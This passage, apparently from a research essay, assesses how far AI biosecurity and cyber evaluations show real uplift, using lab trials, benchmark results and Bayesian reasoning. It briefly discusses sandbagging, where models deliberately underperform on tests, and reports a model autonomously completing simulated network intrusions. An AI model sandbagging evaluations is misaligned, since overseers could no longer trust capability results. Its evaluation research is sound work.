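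To estimate roughly what better advice could have achieved, suppose all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded. About 25 people would then have completed the cloning task, or 32% of the group, compared with 18% of the internet-only group. This is probably too optimistic, because people who found a workable plan may also have been better at lab work. If the 31 who did not find one had succeeded at half that rate, the total would be about 18 people, or 24%.

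The effect on the core sequence would be smaller. Four of the 12 people who succeeded at cloning also completed the other two core tasks. If 25 people succeeded at cloning and the same share completed the other two, about eight people, or 11% of the group, would complete all three. That would be more than the internet-only group's 6.6%, but a trial of this size would usually fail to detect the difference. Virus production would also remain a barrier even with better advice on cloning, since only 18% of the model group managed it.

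SecureBio and RAND both already had a position on this question. SecureBio co-created VCT, and one of the researchers behind the reanalysis also helped write the article by Jia and colleagues, which had argued a week earlier that tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than people think. RAND had published Brent and McKelvey's similar argument in 2025. Staff from both organisations had helped with the original trial. A finding that novices fail because of bad advice, which better models could correct, suits that position. However, the finding that high-scoring models gave bad advice reflects poorly on benchmarks, and someone else could check the counts against the notebooks they came from.

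### Whether newer models would do better

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written prompts much better. If so, the null result may not hold for current models. The better handling of bad prompts could matter more, because novices tend to write them and may not know enough to write better ones.

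The 2026 models have passed a more realistic test than a multiple-choice exam, since it uses a problem that real novices failed at. But the test covers only what models write, and nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of what novices can do with 2026 models.

Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, find that many tasks in these benchmarks, which test models alone, are no longer informative. But they also find that recent gains have come mostly on the difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks. That makes it more plausible that newer models would also help more in a laboratory.

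Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) report less encouraging results in *LabBench*. Their company, Gamow Labs, built the test from 20 decisions in real laboratories' records. It is separate from FutureHouse's LAB-Bench. An AI agent gets the records up to the moment of a decision and must choose the next experiment. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.

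A one-sentence hint was enough to show that the models had the necessary knowledge. An experienced biologist could often supply such a hint, while a novice usually couldn't, so the same model may be much more useful to the biologist. The 41% score may somewhat understate the models' judgement, because the criteria depend on what the laboratory decided, and another choice might have been just as sensible. The scores are also imprecise because there were only 20 tasks, with one attempt at each.

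OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a similar test, with 100 tasks that use raw data from routine experiments. OpenAI built it because benchmarks made from figures in scientific papers may miss the failed experiments and conflicting observations of everyday work. Both are common when novices do laboratory work.

Only another trial can settle how much newer models help. After seeing the 2025 result, forecasters expected 7% of novices with models to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. They made those forecasts before the reanalysis, which would probably have led some of them to go higher. A trial would need about 300 people in each group, around four times as many as Active Site had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 12%. It would be cheaper to make the tasks easier or give people more time, so that more of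 them finish.

Luca Righetti, one of the researchers who ran the trial, explains in a post for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, why such trials are rare. This one took four people more than a year, and companies released four leading models while the participants were still working. It cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million he gives for LAB-Bench but well above his estimate of $0.4 million for VCT. He thinks the main obstacle is finding people who can run trials well, and he would like to see a new trial about every six months.

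Righetti also warns that a trial may underestimate how much a model can help people outside it. A trial measures the model and its users together, and many participants may have been slow to learn to use the models well. People may improve with practice, and other companies may build tools that make a model easier to use in a laboratory.

Both laboratory trials tested only novices, so neither measured how much a model helps trained biologists in the lab. Righetti expects trials with experts to be much harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit, and if they are working on something new, the researchers have no established protocol to judge success against.

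## What a pass and a fail can each establish

Laboratory trials like Active Site's are too slow and expensive to repeat for every new model, so question scores are often a large part of the evidence a developer has when deciding how to release one. Question tests are much better suited to giving good evidence that a model lacks a capability (ruling it out) than that it has one (ruling it in).

A model must be able to answer questions to give most kinds of help, but that ability is rarely enough. If an expert describes a failed experiment clearly and a model can't work out what went wrong, the model is unlikely to get a novice through the same experiment. A model that can work it out may still be of little use to the novice, who has to notice the problem, describe it and carry out the advice. Ho and Berg therefore treat poor scores as good evidence that a model adds minimal risk, but call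 high scores "highly ambiguous".

A fail is reassuring only if the test is sensitive to the capability being tested and the testers elicit the model's abilities adequately, two conditions given in NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, which sets out plans for a group of biological testers. A fail can also mislead because some models may recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* describes sandbagging as an increasingly relevant problem that nobody has conclusively solved, and warns that a company could suppress its model's score on a dangerous capability while the capability itself kept growing.

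A case from cyber security shows how a fail can mislead. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated computer networks for models to attack. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview couldn't complete one called Cooling Tower, which focuses on the systems that run industrial equipment. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* points out that the model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the fail was poor evidence about its skill with industrial systems. A newer version of the same model later completed the whole simulation in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

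### How far a result should move an estimate

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model could give real uplift. Suppose also that 99% of models capable of real uplift pass a certain test, and that 5% of incapable models pass it too. If the new model passes, Bayes' rule gives the updated chance that it is capable:

P(capable | pass) = (0.99 × 0.20) / (0.99 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) ≈ 83%

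A pass would be strong evidence that a model can provide uplift if few incapable models passed. But models can get better at answering questions without getting better at everything else that uplift requires, and then more incapable models pass. If 90% of incapable models pass, along with all capable ones, a pass raises the estimated probability that a model can provide uplift only from 20% to about 22%.

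| Incapable models that pass | Chance of real uplift after a pass | Chance of real uplift after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 33% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 22% | 2.4% |

A fail would still be informative in the bottom row, where it lowers the estimate from 20% to about 2%. But frontier models have mostly stopped failing. GPT-6 Astra is an exception, since it scored below OpenAI's expert threshold on ProtocolQA. If a model had to reach that threshold to help a novice, this fail would show that Astra couldn't, whatever it scored on the other question sets. OpenAI didn't draw that conclusion, so it presumably doesn't think a model has to reach the threshold to be dangerous.

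Adding more saturated tests doesn't help much. In the bottom row, a capable model is only 1.1 times as likely to pass as an incapable one. Passing four such tests would raise the estimate from 20% to 27% if the results were independent. It seems likely that general ability explains all four passes, in which case the increase would be smaller.

All these percentages are invented, and nobody can replace them with real ones yet. To measure how many incapable models pass, researchers would first need uplift trials to identify which models are incapable. The 99% is also too high if testers elicit models badly or models sandbag. If 30% of capable models failed for such reasons, a fail in the top row would leave a 7% chance of real uplift instead of 0.3%. In the bottom row, a fail would raise the estimate from 20% to 43%, because capable models would fail more often than incapable ones. If a frontier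 model fails a test that nearly all its rivals pass, the testers should check their methods before treating the result as reassuring.

### When precautions are worth taking

A developer doesn't need to be sure that a model is dangerous before restricting it. SecureBio argues that wrongly ruling out a biological risk costs far more than wrongly suspecting one. If k is how many times more it costs to miss a capable model than to restrict an incapable one, restrictions are worthwhile when:

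P(capable) > 1 / (1 + k)

With a k of 20, the cut-off is about 5%. A developer whose initial estimate is 20% should therefore restrict the model before running any test. A pass doesn't change that decision, whether it raises the estimate to 22% or to 83%. Only a fail can change it, so a test that no frontier model fails is useless for this decision, although a pass on a better test could still justify stronger restrictions.

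Anthropic reasoned in much this way when it added protections to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't clearly rule out the risk. Ho and Berg conclude that the evaluations of the time were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. But they think Anthropic was "largely justified", because the evaluations made the danger plausible and gave no good grounds for dismissing it. These judgements are consistent, since a 22% chance that a model is dangerous is too low to conclude that it is, but too high for most people to ignore.

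But if every frontier model passes, the argument supports restricting all of them, however many are harmless. Whether that is acceptable depends on k, the number of times worse a miss is than a false alarm, and no test of a model can measure k. Someone who thinks a miss is only twice as bad needs a chance above 33% to justify a restriction, so 22% isn't enough.

Better safeguards make a false alarm less harmful. Hindustan Times reports that the filters on Claude Fable 5 originally blocked many ordinary biology questions, and that an August 2026 update cut these false blocks by about 85%. A smaller chance of danger is enough to justify a restriction that hinders fewer researchers.

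### The case for keeping the tests

SecureBio ranks evidence about biological risk in four tiers. The weakest is theoretical argument, such as reasoning from past weapons programmes. Model evaluations, from multiple-choice exams to long computer tasks, are the second tier, and uplift studies with people in real laboratories are the third. The strongest evidence would be an attack or near miss involving AI. Even that might not be conclusive, because investigators would have to show that the attacker would have failed without the model.

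Question tests hold their place in this ranking partly because they usually cost less than uplift studies. SecureBio estimates that a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, while an uplift study large enough to be informative costs millions. By Righetti's figures, though, LAB-Bench cost more than Active Site's trial. Reuse saves more, because testers can rerun a finished benchmark on every new model for a fraction of the original cost, while a new trial needs new participants and months of laboratory time. SecureBio compares evaluations to test-tube studies in drug development, which are less realistic than clinical trials but let researchers screen many more candidates.

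Trial results also go out of date. Active Site's null result applies to the models of mid-2025, and extending it to newer models requires a separate argument. A reader of SecureBio's post pointed out that a positive result would last longer, because later models would presumably be at least as capable.

SecureBio proposes connecting the two kinds of evidence. Researchers can record the model mistakes that misled people during a trial, turn them into test questions, and run those questions on each new model. SecureBio calls such questions "correlates of uplift", by analogy with the blood measurements that vaccine researchers use to estimate whether someone is protected. Rodriguez and colleagues took a first step by reporting that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled Active Site's participants.

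Researchers can confirm that scores on such questions predict uplift only if some trials find an effect. SecureBio considers only Active Site's trial large enough to count, and that trial found no significant effect. For now, researchers can identify promising questions but have no measured uplift to compare the scores with.

Smaller models are a more immediate reason to keep the tests. The 90% in the bottom row of the table is for frontier models. A much smaller share will pass among weak or highly specialised models, and among models from which a developer has tried to remove hazardous knowledge. It is easy to check whether one of these models fails, and doing so is especially useful before an open-weight release, which a developer can't take back.

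SecureBio, which builds such tests and so has an interest in defending them, acknowledges that a model may have seen the answers in training and that companies have more reason to game a test once it affects their decisions. SecureBio also warns that usefulness can jump suddenly. AI coding agents spread very quickly once they were good enough for real work, and nobody knows in advance which benchmark score would mark a similar point in biology.

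### What the critics ask for

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the early evidence and thought it too thin to support popular concern. They ask for precise threat models, which describe how a given type of AI would help someone cause harm. They also want researchers to study every step of an attack, not only a model's biological knowledge, and to run realistic tests with proper controls.

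The criticism of the early uplift studies was fair. In one from 2023, small groups of students used chatbots to explore how to plan an attack, and the researchers concluded that models would make dangerous agents widely accessible. But no group worked with the internet alone, so the study couldn't show that the chatbots added anything. RAND then ran a planning exercise with 45 people, and OpenAI ran one with 100. Both included internet-only groups, and neither found a statistically significant benefit. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but didn't fully disclose its methods or the statistical significance.

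Peppin and colleagues concluded that the language models of 2024 posed no immediate risk. That goes somewhat further than the studies allow, since a trial with 45 people can easily miss a moderate effect. The conclusion is also out of date, because Zhang and colleagues have since found that models from 2025 helped novices a great deal with written biology tasks. Several contributors to the Peppin paper worked at Cohere or Mistral, which develop models and would bear the cost of stricter rules. The paper's requests for better methods are still sound, and Active Site's trial met several of them by using a control group and real laboratory work.

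Much of the disagreement with SecureBio is about the burden of proof. Peppin and colleagues want good evidence that AI increases the risk before governments and companies devote so much attention to it, which means ruling the capability in. SecureBio worries about the danger of waiting for such evidence and uses the tests mainly to rule capabilities out. The figures in the table above are compatible with either position.

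A precise threat model would help both sides, because it would specify which skills an attacker needs. For example, if Jia and colleagues are right that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, even a clear fail on VCT would rule out little. NTI says that nobody can infer a change in risk from a score without specifying the attacker, the setting and the route to harm, and showing that the model would remove an obstacle on that route.

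### Whether the tests understate danger

A fail can also be falsely reassuring, because a model tested on answering questions unaided may do more with software tools, with time to work through many steps as an agent, or with an expert user. Lee and colleagues, who tested agents on specialised biological software, recommend further tests of what agents can design, which a written exam can't measure.

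The argument about expert users is more contentious. Some people who work on biosecurity think researchers should worry less about novices and more about people with training. Aum Shinrikyo had trained specialists, and American investigators blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on a government biodefence scientist. Experts also know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they might get dangerous help from a model long before a novice could. If so, a developer that waited for novice trials to show an effect would get its warning too late.

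The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. Suppose one person in a million would attempt an attack, whatever their training. The expected number of attackers would be 300 among 300 million novices and 0.03 among 30,000 experts. In the earlier illustration of the four steps, help with planning added almost seven percentage points to a trained biologist's chance of success and 1.8 to a novice's. On these numbers, novices would still account for nearly all of the added risk.

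The result depends heavily on the novice's 1.8-point gain. Experts would account for more of the added risk if the model raised a novice's chance by less than about 0.0007 points. The increase could be that small if one of the later steps is nearly impossible without training. The result also depends on the assumption about intent, because people may seek training as part of a plan to do harm. Past cases are consistent with novices rarely getting far, but there are too few to estimate how rarely.

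The comparison also leaves out everyone in between. American universities alone produce over a million biology graduates in ten years, most of whom have some laboratory experience but aren't specialists. SecureBio expects the first offenders to be people who were already "almost capable" and needed only a little extra help. A trial that recruits only complete beginners can't show how much a model would help such people.

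Experts don't necessarily benefit first. If a model's knowledge falls between a novice's and a specialist's, only the novice can learn something new from it, although it may save the specialist time. This was probably true of 2023 models in virology. Models now outscore virologists on questions from the virologists' own fields, so there is much more room for models to help them. Hindustan Times quotes Anthropic as saying in August that Claude Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and provide operational support on others. This is a developer's judgement of its own model, and the quoted statement includes no estimate of how much better experts do with the model's help.

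A high question score is also better evidence that a model would help experts than that it would help novices. A virologist with a laboratory can already notice a problem, describe it and carry out the advice, so fewer steps separate a good answer from a good result. Experts are also more likely to have access to equipment. Ho and Berg report the objection that suitable laboratories are expensive and hard to acquire without attracting attention, and the reply that many people already have access to one. The objection is strongest for a novice starting from nothing, while the reply applies to people who already work in a laboratory.

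The expert argument therefore seems right about where tests and trials are weakest, but it hasn't established that experts account for most of the risk. Researchers could learn more by giving trained biologists two harmless tasks of similar difficulty, one with a model and one without, in random order. Each biologist would serve as their own control, so the large differences in experience between biologists would matter less.

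### Tests closer to the act

In some newer tests, models do part of the work instead of answering questions about it. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents biology tasks such as writing code for laboratory robots and designing pieces of DNA. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes the aim as testing what models can do rather than what they know. All the agents beat the median expert, though they were weaker where a task required novel reasoning. Agents can therefore beat the expert baseline on a more realistic test as soon as it appears, and a pass is then just as difficult for the test's makers to interpret.

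RAND's *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026) tested eight models as agents on designing DNA and using a machine that makes it. *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), a summary from the University of Virginia, reports that models older than GPT-5 consistently made one small mistake that would have ruined the result. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro reliably produced designs that passed every check, including expert review.

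The researchers also tested one harmless design in a laboratory. An agent running on o3 had designed DNA for a protein that glows, and bacteria given the DNA glowed. The agent's instructions needed only minor changes. This is surprising because o3 belongs to the older generation. However, RAND reports that every model produced coherent designs in some attempts, so o3 may have succeeded here despite usually failing. An average score can therefore understate the danger from someone who can try many times and recognise a good result.

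Four of the models refused every request that involved a virus. RAND's team didn't seriously try to bypass the refusals, and it warned against treating them as effective protection. Under NTI's distinctions, the refusals are evidence about safeguards in one particular setup, not about what the models are able to do.

These evaluations come closer to an attack than VCT does, but each still leaves out most of what an attack involves. RAND's agents used a simulated version of the machine, had some of the materials already chosen for them, and worked without a person alongside them. Their task covered only one part of the production step, so a pass is no evidence about delivering a weapon or avoiding detection.

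In cyber security, a test can use the task itself, because breaking into a simulated network takes much the same actions as breaking into a real one and harms nobody. AISI's simulation The Last Ones has 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

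Testing the steps one at a time could easily hide how much small improvements matter. If each step succeeds independently and one failure ends the attempt, finishing 30% of attempts takes a success rate of about 96.3% per step. The newer version of the model finished six of its ten attempts, which takes about 98.4%. A two-point rise on a test of single steps would look like noise when scores are already near the maximum, yet it would double the number of completed attacks. With only ten attempts each, the difference between the two versions could also be due to chance. If they were equally capable, a gap at least this large in the newer version's favour would still appear almost one time in five.

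AISI concludes from these results that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it has access to the network. This rules a capability in, which no score on a set of cyber security questions could have done. But AISI gave the model access to a network with no active defenders, and didn't penalise the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore can't say whether the model could break into a well-defended system, and is building simulations with active defences to find out.

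Even strong evidence that a model has a capability doesn't establish that harm will follow. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that sceptics argue GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, and that GPT-5.5's launch didn't lead to a catastrophe. The absence of a catastrophe after one launch is weak evidence that a model is safe, since safeguards may have worked or attackers may have needed more time. But it does show that a passing score can't be used as an estimate of what people will do with the model.

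### Reporting standards and new institutions

Developers could learn more from existing tests by deciding in advance what the results would mean. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. It was developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Under the standard, a report should state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out. It should also describe how the testers elicited the model's performance, which safeguards were active, and what evidence would prove the overall conclusion wrong.

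Ho and Berg give the example of an uplift trial for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times the score of people using only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so the threshold was 125%. Anthropic didn't publish the range of possible scores, so readers couldn't tell whether anyone could have reached the threshold. If nobody could, the trial could not have shown significant additional risk.

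Some test details could help an attacker, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers share those details with an independent body, which would publish a statement for the developer's report. The standard covers the quality of the reporting, not of the tests, so a developer could follow it fully and still rely on a test that every frontier model passes. Readers could at least see the problem from the report.

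NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, is trying to get testers in different countries to interpret results in the same way. It convenes a working group with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing. Participants come by invitation from organisations in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, and NTI doesn't publish the list of members. The group plans to produce a research agenda, a classification of evaluations, a shared reporting template and an exercise in interpreting results. It won't test models or decide whether to release them.

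The exercise may be the most useful of the four. Participants will apply the same finding to decisions about safeguards and release, then work out whether they disagree about the evidence, the threat or the level of risk that justifies action. Two organisations could agree that a model has a 22% chance of giving real uplift and still make opposite decisions because one thinks a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm and the other thinks it is twice as bad, a disagreement that more testing wouldn't resolve.

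In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent nonprofit with £100 million of public money. According to the announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to a further £200 million, mostly in credits for using their models and computing power. One of the lab's two objectives, according to Hindustan Times, is to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. But its first projects are to detect biological threats earlier and speed up development of vaccines and treatments, so it may not produce better tests of models soon.

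That work could still affect how much caution a test result justifies. Earlier detection and faster vaccines would limit the damage from any outbreak, including one that a wrongly cleared model helped someone start. If they reduced the harm of wrongly clearing a model from 20 times that of wrongly restricting one to ten times, the minimum chance of real uplift that justifies a restriction would rise from about 5% to about 9%.
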